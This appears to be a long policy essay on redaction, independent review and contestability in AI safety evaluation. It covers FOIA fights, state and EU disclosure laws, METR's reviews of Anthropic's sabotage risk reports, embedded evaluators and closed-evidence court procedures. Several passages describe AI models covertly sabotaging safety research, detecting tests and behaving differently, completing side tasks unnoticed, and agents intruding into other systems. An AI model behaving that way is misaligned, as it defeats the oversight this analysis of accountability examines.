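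The government produced 132 pages by mid-September. AI commentator Gary Marcus, who received them from Protect Democracy, announced the release in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), subtitled "Very partly". The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

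The most detailed description of the refusal is in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, which based it on the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. Before the refusal, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that AI companies received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records showing the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the cyber director's office, replying for all four bodies, withheld 30 records in full and claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

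| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. Exemption 5 covers privileged material, such as legal advice and internal deliberation.

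The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The official said the White House would not describe the framework because officials need not broadcast unclassified things, but according to the October letter, disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". There may be an innocent explanation. The official may have spoken loosely, or someone may have classified the document later. Barack Obama's 2009 order on classified information allows officials to classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. Or the seven pages may include the classified threshold, in which case the government could black out the threshold and release the rest.

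The government's refusal to release even one sentence of the framework is the weakest part of its position. The executive order has already made the 30-day limit public. Axios reported that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Publishing that sentence would not help an attacker. A judge could read all seven pages in private in less than half an hour.

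The other exemptions may not cover the framework itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the privilege for internal deliberation does not protect rules an agency has adopted. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge refused to apply that privilege to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely in the government, and criticised governing by "secret law". For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with officials. A framework that officials wrote for companies does not obviously fit that description. The classification claim will therefore probably matter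 most, and judges defer to the government more on classification than on the other claims.

The government has a better case for withholding the 28 messages. Its stated reason is that it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes. Such lists have commercial value, and an attacker seeking access to an unreleased model might want to know which organisations already have it. Despite both concerns, officials could still publish the criteria for choosing partners.

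Critics can learn from an index of records even when the government withholds every record on it. The earliest message about trusted partners is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished writing the rules. The only record the government listed on legal authority is a privileged draft of the executive order. Either the government has no final document setting out the legal basis, or its search missed one. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the request covered them. Protect Democracy can ask the court to look into these points without learning anything about how to test a model.

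This process may take a while. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. The index arrived 84 days after the request, and a month after the date on which Congress was due to decide about GOLD EAGLE's legal protections. In the meantime, OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review and released it.

Few requesters get this far quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026), the lawyer Adam Marshall reports a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and the largest backlog ever. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. With delays this long, a Vaughn index is nearly useless for challenging a decision that a minister must make within 48 hours, though it can help people challenge a rule that officials will apply for years.

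### Redaction rules for companies

FOIA applies to agencies, so no one can use it to demand an index from a company that has blacked out part of its own safety report. Newer AI rules place a lighter duty on developers. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the gravest risks.

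| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds for a cut | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Much the same as California | Keeping safety and security measures effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
| What the company must say about a cut | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for the cut allows | Much the same as California | No express duty to explain each cut, though a model summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms |
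| Who keeps the original | The developer, for five years | The developer, for at least five years | The company. The EU's AI Office also receives the full documents, with cuts only where national security law requires them |
| Who can challenge a cut | The state attorney general can sue over violations. Readers have no appeal | The same | The AI Office can question the company. Readers have no appeal |

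California requires developers to describe the "character and justification" of a cut. The description resembles a short Vaughn entry, but no judge decides whether the justification is true. The attorney general can act against an unnecessary cut, but would usually have to suspect one first, and the main clue is the company's own explanation. A developer could write "marking notes removed for public safety" and be right about 15 of the 18 pages, and nobody outside the company would know that the explanation was wrong about the other three.

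The European arrangement has nearly the opposite weakness. The AI Office holds the full text and can compare it with the published summary without waiting for a complaint. But the public may not know what kind of material is missing, so an outside expert cannot tell the AI Office where to look. A law could require both a public explanation of each cut and an unredacted copy for the regulator. It would still need to give someone outside the regulator a right to request a second review.

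### A committee for restrictions

A code proposed in July 2026 would bring some of this to AI safety research, where there may be no applicable freedom-of-information law. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out eight principles for publishers, funders and laboratories. The code defines four levels of disclosure and includes a procedure for settling disputes about information hazards. A committee would sign and log each restriction, re-examine it later, and hear appeals.

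Each step addresses a different weakness in ordinary redaction. A signature makes particular people responsible for the judgement that a passage is dangerous. A log lets outsiders see how often the committee restricts research and on what grounds. If the original reason for withholding material has expired, for example because an institute has retired its test tasks, re-examination would require the committee to find another reason or release the material. An appeal lets people challenge a decision without hiring a lawyer.

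The appeal is probably the weakest part. If the members who imposed a restriction also hear the appeal, the objector does not get the impartial judgment Pettit asks for. If different people hear it, they need the expertise to judge the hazard and permission to read the material, and small fields have few such people. A committee could also restrict too much because its members would be blamed for allowing a dangerous paper but hardly ever for withholding a useful one.

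The code is not a law, so it depends on journals, funders or laboratories requiring compliance for publication, money or employment. Navaie recognises that whoever adopts it first may be at a disadvantage, and treats adoption as a coordination problem. A pilot check of ten papers on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems' goals compatible with human values) gives some evidence that current habits are poor. Only one paper met the test for transparency and disclosure, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded all ten alone, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent verification could be as high as about 28%. The pilot supports the case for more checking, but it does not test whether a committee would provide it.

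### Do people accept reasons without an open process?

All of these devices give outsiders reasons in place of full disclosure. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues, political scientists in Sweden, tested whether people find that acceptable. Their experiments used short invented accounts of representatives making decisions in schools. In some versions the representatives decided behind closed doors, in others they did so and then carefully justified the decision, and in others the process was open. The researchers measured how far participants accepted the procedure.

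Openness could make people more willing to accept a decision, but so could a careful justification after a closed meeting. An open process did better only when participants saw the representatives weigh each other's arguments seriously, much as theorists of deliberative democracy would wish. It had no such advantage when participants saw ordinary bargaining. This is encouraging for an institute that cannot let the public watch it mark 40 tasks.

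A school decision is different from a decision about a model that might help someone attack a power grid. De Fine Licht's *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) reports another experiment, in which transparency did more for acceptance in areas such as culture and leisure than where decisions involved trade-offs with human life and well-being. Decisions about dangerous AI models are closer to the second kind, so publishing the details might not reassure people even where it is safe.

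Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of a procedure's quality. Participants judged the representatives' reasons without being able to check them, as most of the public would have to do with a minister's statement. If a justification makes people more willing to accept a sound decision, it may do the same for a mistaken one. If the minister explained very clearly why she applied the threshold of 24 and why the tasks must stay secret, many people would reasonably be satisfied, even though the score would still include the three wrongly credited solutions.

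## Outside evaluators who see the unredacted evidence

Somebody outside the institute has to read and re-mark the model's answers to find the three wrongly credited solutions in the 40-task case. If the answers are too dangerous to publish, the institute can show them to a cleared reviewer, someone outside the deciding body who is allowed to see the withheld evidence but must keep it confidential. The public then has to rely on the reviewer's word, and how much it should trust that word depends mostly on the terms under which the reviewer works.

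### How a confidential review works

In AI, the company under review usually picks the reviewer. Even a company choosing in good faith may prefer people it finds easy to work with. The same is true of the institute if it picks the person who re-marks its tests. A court or parliamentary committee could choose instead, but it would need advice on who is competent.

The reviewer's access determines which mistakes they can find. With only a written report, they can check whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it describes. If they also have the model's answers, they can re-mark them and discover that the correct score is 23. To discover that the model could have solved 32 tasks with better tools, they need the model itself and enough time and computing power to rerun the tests.

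The reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement before seeing anything. A narrow agreement would forbid them to describe the attack methods but let them announce that they counted 23 solutions. A broad one might forbid them to disclose anything they learn, including that count.

The institute will want to read the reviewer's draft to make sure it reveals nothing dangerous. This is reasonable, but it can give the institute control over the findings, especially if the institute can stop publication altogether instead of just blacking out an attack method. Along with the verdict, readers therefore need to know what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer asked for and did not get, and whether anybody cut the text.

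### What a reviewer can say about the redactions

If a reviewer says only that they have read everything and agree with the institute, the public would learn that one more expert holds this view, but not whether the reviewer based it on the published score, the hidden answers or a general distrust of the developer. A critic would have nothing specific to reply to.

Suppose the reviewer says instead that nothing in the redacted pages would change a reader's mind about whether the model reached the threshold. This claim is narrower but more useful, because it covers the one thing outsiders can't check. If it is true, they can judge the rest of the argument from the published text, including whether 60% is a sensible threshold, without deferring to the reviewer. The claim is also easier to disprove if the pages are ever released. It would be just as useful for the reviewer to say that the conclusion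 depends on pages 4 to 18 of the marking notes, because critics would then know which pages to ask a judge to read.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calls for outside reviewers to say whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with a report. A reviewer with no disagreements will answer no, even if a redacted passage is what convinced them. A better test, which appears elsewhere in the policy, is whether someone who has read only the public version could meaningfully assess the conclusions.

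### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has published some of the most detailed accounts of such reviews. Several concern Anthropic's reports on sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. For example, a model might secretly spoil safety research or plant weaknesses in code.

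In the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal critique by its staff (METR, 2025). Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR reports that both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

The second review covered the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team received the unredacted report on 11 February 2026, discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and asked for more information on over two dozen points.

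Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR mostly accepted these labels, though it noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought Anthropic could publish some of one passage with little downside. It judged that disclosing all five would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk, and that the redacted information did not greatly influence its own conclusions.

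That is close to the statement an outsider needs, but it covers only the five passages. Anthropic also told METR various things privately that it left out of the report, and METR did not review whether those omissions were appropriate. A company can avoid redacting a fact by leaving it out of the report.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it was less satisfied with the reasoning. One major objection concerned evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without analyzing in depth how often the model detected that they were tests.

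METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The system card, Anthropic's public document describing the model, showed that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after someone followed up with them, which METR thought might have put pressure on them.

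Anyone could have made the point about the survey by comparing two public documents, but other findings required access to unpublished information. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. METR also learned that an automated check for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. The published review discloses both the flawed experiments and the failed check, so the public learned something about the hidden evidence as well as METR's opinion of it.

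In several places METR dropped or softened a criticism because of a private explanation. It marks these places, but readers cannot judge the explanations themselves. They can see the effect of Anthropic's revisions, because METR published its reviews of both the February and March versions of the report and listed the criticisms it had removed, two of which were significant.

Anthropic also had to approve the review before publication. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and says that nothing it removed was important to its major conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but a veto would have been visible because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to limit this approval power to redactions.

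METR finished its review weeks after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and says it was more confident in its conclusion because those weeks had passed without a major incident. The review made Anthropic answer for its reasoning and improve its report, but it gave nobody a chance to contest the release beforehand. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review for an analysis of risks from automated research.

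METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies, had weaker terms in one respect, because any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. The public would not have been able to tell a company that withdrew because it disliked the findings from one that had never joined. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that it mentioned companies' redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

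### When Anthropic has to obtain a review

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic has amended it several times since. The policy requires an external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, calls this a very high bar.

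The bar also measures only AI research ability. If a model could help a team design a new biological weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, the policy would not require an outside review, however much of the report Anthropic redacted. Yet Anthropic is most likely to have good reasons for heavy redaction in biology, which is also where outsiders most need someone to check.

A report counts as significantly redacted if Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides that it is. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

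When a review does happen, the terms are fairly strong. Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there. Their success should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar firms. The Trust must approve them. Anthropic may redact the copy it gives them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The policy does not give Anthropic the general veto it had over METR's review.

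Reviewers cannot stop a release. They may receive the report up to a week after the board does, by which time the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review itself, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time. That report did include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. A model can read far more than a small team of people, but this review offers limited reassurance because Anthropic trained the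 reviewer, and METR's main complaint had been that Anthropic's tests might not reveal how its models really behave.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Someone who reviews a finished report mostly sees what its authors chose to include. An evaluator working inside the company could follow a model's training and notice things that nobody had reported. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

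Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first outside evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an earlier open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

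On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and the evaluators and press reports describe other terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
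| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | A narrower scope than METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site. OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire will publish findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

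Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most informative. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them, and this kind of explanation makes a redaction tolerable.

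A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. This protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony about its own mistakes. If only one engineer remembered that a test had failed, and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something but not what it was.

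The engineer might not come forward anyway. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Either way, other staff have a reason to be careful about talking to evaluators.

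In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not regard their access as normal. Still, the assessors can examine models and training data that outsiders have rarely seen, and their published reports will make it clearer how much the limits matter.

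### Why developers limit access

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Security is the most serious of these grounds because anyone who steals a model's files can run it without safeguards, and each extra person with access gives a thief another target.

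The obvious reply is to give evaluators the same vetting and machines as employees. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already include a secure on-site environment. A team of six adds little risk in a company where hundreds of people can see the same material. This reply is weaker for the most tightly guarded files, which few employees can open.

Companies also worry that an evaluator will take their methods to a competitor. OpenAI's protocols address this with conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. These seem proportionate if they restrict where evaluators work next but not what they conclude.

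A company's claim that a request is infeasible is harder to judge from outside. Sometimes the data an evaluator wants doesn't exist in a usable form, or engineers would need weeks to extract it. But a company can also claim this about almost any inconvenient request. If evaluators can list each request the company refused and the reason it gave, readers can at least see any pattern in the refusals.

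Slack messages include a lot of private conversation unrelated to safety, so a company has good reason not to open all of them. It could let evaluators search for particular incidents and keep a log of the searches. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but for now the company being evaluated is writing the standards.

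### Payment, continued access and a small profession

CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on who will pay evaluators: "the problem, as always, is money". An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to be agreeable. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but its joint business with Anthropic may be worth more. Nonprofits that rely on donations avoid this problem, but their budgets are tiny compared with those of the companies they examine. The companies could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the evaluators.

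Donations do not solve the problem of access. An evaluator can't do its work without the company's cooperation, and a company that decides against another review need not explain why. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that evaluators can still criticise a company that controls their access. But METR accepted the conclusion of the report it criticised, so its example doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a model on sale was too dangerous. An agreement that covers the next several models, whatever the evaluator finds, would let evaluators be candid with less risk of losing access.

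The same few organisations also do most of the outside evaluation. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, begun investigating Anthropic's own incidents and agreed to assess OpenAI. Its experience makes it a better reviewer, but if it missed something, there might be nobody else with the skill and access to notice. A company that rejected METR could also plausibly claim that it couldn't find a replacement.

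Even independent evaluators with full access may be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the test's specific settings.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

A government institute may still need a developer's permission to test its models, even though it doesn't need the developer's money. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) described how leading companies promised in 2023 to let Britain's institute test their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access before releasing a model. The American institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August.

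Britain's AI Security Institute publishes many of its results but withholds details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. In May 2024 it reported that simple techniques could get past the safeguards of all five models it tested, which it identified by colours such as Red and Purple. As with GAO's platforms A to D, readers could not question a particular company about the result. Later that year the British and American institutes published joint reports on named models, including versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1. These reports gave the scores and described the kinds of test, but did not include all of the tasks.

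The institute is part of a government department and does not decide whether companies may release their models. No statute requires it to publish, so its openness depends on ministers continuing to allow it. Outside researchers can compare its scores with their own, which makes it easier to check than a body that publishes nothing, but it lacks a court's independence.

Its American counterpart shows how quickly such a practice can end. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times, reports that in June 2026 officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the president's executive order. They had already made it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI kept testing, but withdrawing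 the announcement made the secret deeper in Pozen's sense, because it hid the participants as well as the test results.

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

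More money would help the centre test more models, but outsiders still couldn't judge the tests if it remained silent about them. The risk of cyberattacks may justify hiding its tasks, but not its scores. If officials wanted to influence the findings, pressure through an informal reporting line would also be harder to detect than a formal instruction, because there might be no document to request.

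### Rules that require or encourage outside audits

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, each promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping that promise. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News, and a company can choose a lenient auditor.

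American states have tried to make outside checks less dependent on developers' goodwill. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they can lawfully answer that they used none. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring developers to be audited. Such an audit is less independent if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan would not reveal that the plan was poor.

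Two California bills introduced in 2025 address other parts of the problem. Under SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some legal protection if people sued them over harm. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but bodies that compete for customers may be tempted to set easy standards, so a lot would depend on how readily the state withdrew its approval. AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. That could expose bad auditors, but it would not require developers to give any auditor access.

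The EU combines outside evaluators with a public body, the AI Office. Companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for the gravest risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable because the profession is so small, but it means a shortage of evaluators reduces scrutiny when more companies need it. The AI Office can at least ask a company to show how hard it looked.

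The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of experts. The European Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, with access to the source code if necessary.

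These experts don't depend on a developer's invitation, and they report to an authority that can order changes or restrict a model. But they first need grounds for suspicion, which they may have to find in public documents that the developer has already redacted. The alert can also be used only to raise a risk that was missed, not to contest one that was overstated. If the institute in the 40-task case had missed that the model could solve 32 tasks, such a panel could press for action on behalf of people who would never have known to complain. A developer whose model could solve only 23 would need some other way to challenge the delay.

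## Contesting a decision when one side cannot see the evidence

If the minister delays a model that really solved only 23 of the 40 tasks, the developer can ask a court to overturn her order. The developer will need to show that the institute wrongly credited three solutions. But some of the tasks may draw on intelligence about real attacks, and the minister may be willing to show the marking notes to a judge but not to the developer.

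The judge could refuse to consider the notes, but the minister might then lose a case she deserved to win. Or the judge could read them after hearing only the minister's account of what they mean. Britain's compromise for such cases is a closed hearing that the excluded party and its lawyers cannot attend. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues on the excluded party's behalf, but cannot share the evidence with that party.

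### From notice to judgment

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after losing *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) in the European Court of Human Rights. The government wanted to deport Chahal, a Sikh activist, and an advisory panel had considered secret evidence against him. He had no lawyer before the panel and never learned what it advised.

The case of a man the courts called AF shows how the newer system works. In May 2006 the Home Secretary served him with a control order, a set of restrictions that a minister could impose on a terrorism suspect without a trial. AF had to stay in his flat for 14 hours a day and wear an electronic tag. He received an open statement of the case against him, while the government kept the rest of its evidence in a closed file for the judge.

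The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. At first the advocate reads only the open papers and can talk freely with the suspect and his lawyers. Once the government hands over the closed file, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with either. The government sees any request for permission and can object. The suspect's lawyers can still write to the advocate, who may only acknowledge the letter.

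The advocate then argues that parts of the closed file are safe to disclose. If the judge agrees, the government must either disclose them or stop relying on them. At the closed hearing, the advocate questions the government's witnesses and tries to show that the remaining evidence is weak. The judge usually writes two judgments, an open one and a closed one that the suspect never reads.

The judge who reviewed AF's order in 2007 accepted that the open papers contained no clear allegation of terrorist activity and that the case against AF was essentially undisclosed. AF did not know what he needed to explain, so he could not usefully tell his advocate anything in advance. For example, if the closed file described a meeting with a suspicious man, only AF might know that they had met to discuss a second-hand car.

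A special advocate in the 40-task case could show that the institute had not followed its own marking rule. But the advocate could not ask the developer's engineers whether the model had seen a particular solution during training, and the engineers are probably the only people who know.

### How much the excluded party must learn

Courts have required a gist, a summary of the secret evidence full enough for the affected party to answer it. The rule comes from *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a European Court of Human Rights case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The court accepted that a special advocate could make up for some secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

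The judges then applied this test to each detainee. Some had learned of particular purchases, documents and meetings, with dates and places, and the court found that sufficient. Two others knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists. They had seen evidence about the money, but not the evidence that connected it to terrorism. They therefore could not answer the central allegation, and the court ruled in their favour.

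Four months later, Britain's highest court applied the rule to AF in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. The government can keep its sources and the detail of its evidence secret. But if the open case consists only of general assertions and the decision depends on closed material, the hearing is unfair, however strong that material looks.

Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, followed the European ruling but thought it was wrong. He argued that a judge who has read overwhelming secret evidence may be sure that nothing the suspect could say would change the result, so cancelling the control order would seem perverse. Lord Phillips replied that judges often cannot be sure of this. The government needed only reasonable suspicion for a control order, and an innocent explanation can remove a suspicion that looks strong on paper. His reply applies especially well to AI tests,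 because a mark on a technical answer can look conclusive until somebody familiar with the model explains it.

The government revoked AF's order rather than tell him more. The rule's main drawback is that a state forced to choose between disclosing a gist and abandoning its decision may abandon a correct one. This could be more serious for an AI model than it was for AF, because the police could still watch him, but nobody can recall a model's files after their release. But a useful gist is rarely as dangerous as the evidence it summarises. The institute could tell the developer that it had credited three attacks that stopped before the final stage, without saying how any of them worked.

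The table sets out what the main cases require. *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) concerned a French and Algerian citizen whom Britain refused to admit. The tribunal told him in its open judgment that its reasons were in the closed one. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi challenged the EU's freezing of his assets. *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), an American case, concerned a Chinese-owned company that President Obama ordered to sell the wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy training area in Oregon. He acted on the advice of the committee that reviews foreign investments.

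| Case | What the state must disclose | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| *A v United Kingdom* | Enough about the allegations for a detainee to instruct his special advocate | Sources and detailed evidence |
| *AF (No 3)* | The same for someone under a control order, even if the secret evidence looks overwhelming | Sources and detailed evidence |
| *ZZ* | The essence of the grounds, in every case | Evidence whose disclosure would harm state security, if the state can satisfy a court of this |
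| *Kadi II* | The evidence it relied on or, at the very least, a statement of reasons. It must also prove at least one sufficient reason in court | Material that a court agrees is too sensitive, perhaps with a summary in its place |
| *Ralls* | Notice of the decision and the unclassified evidence behind it, with a chance to rebut that evidence | All classified evidence |

The American rule is the easiest for a government to comply with, because officials decide what to classify. If the institute's whole file were classified, *Ralls* would entitle the developer to notice and an opportunity to reply, but to none of the evidence. Under the European cases, the duty to disclose depends on what the affected party needs to know, so classifying more documents does not reduce it.

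*Kadi II* adds a safeguard against decisions that officials take on trust. The EU had sanctioned Kadi because the United Nations had, and the UN had given it a summary of the reasons but not the evidence. The EU's highest court found most of the reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the EU could not prove any of them. A minister who had seen only the institute's score would have similar trouble proving it was right if the developer disputed it.

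A developer in Britain is less certain to get a gist. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011) the Supreme Court refused one to an immigration officer who claimed he had lost his security clearance through discrimination. The judges thought less was at stake than in a case about liberty. A closer precedent is the case of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury shut out of Britain's financial markets in 2009 over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the bank was entitled to the same kind of disclosure as AF. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the Treasury's order, partly because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to object beforehand.

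### What special advocates think of the system

Special advocates, the lawyers who do this work, have been among its harshest critics. In 2011 the government proposed extending closed hearings to ordinary civil claims, such as claims for damages against the intelligence services. Most of the country's special advocates signed a response calling such hearings inherently unfair.

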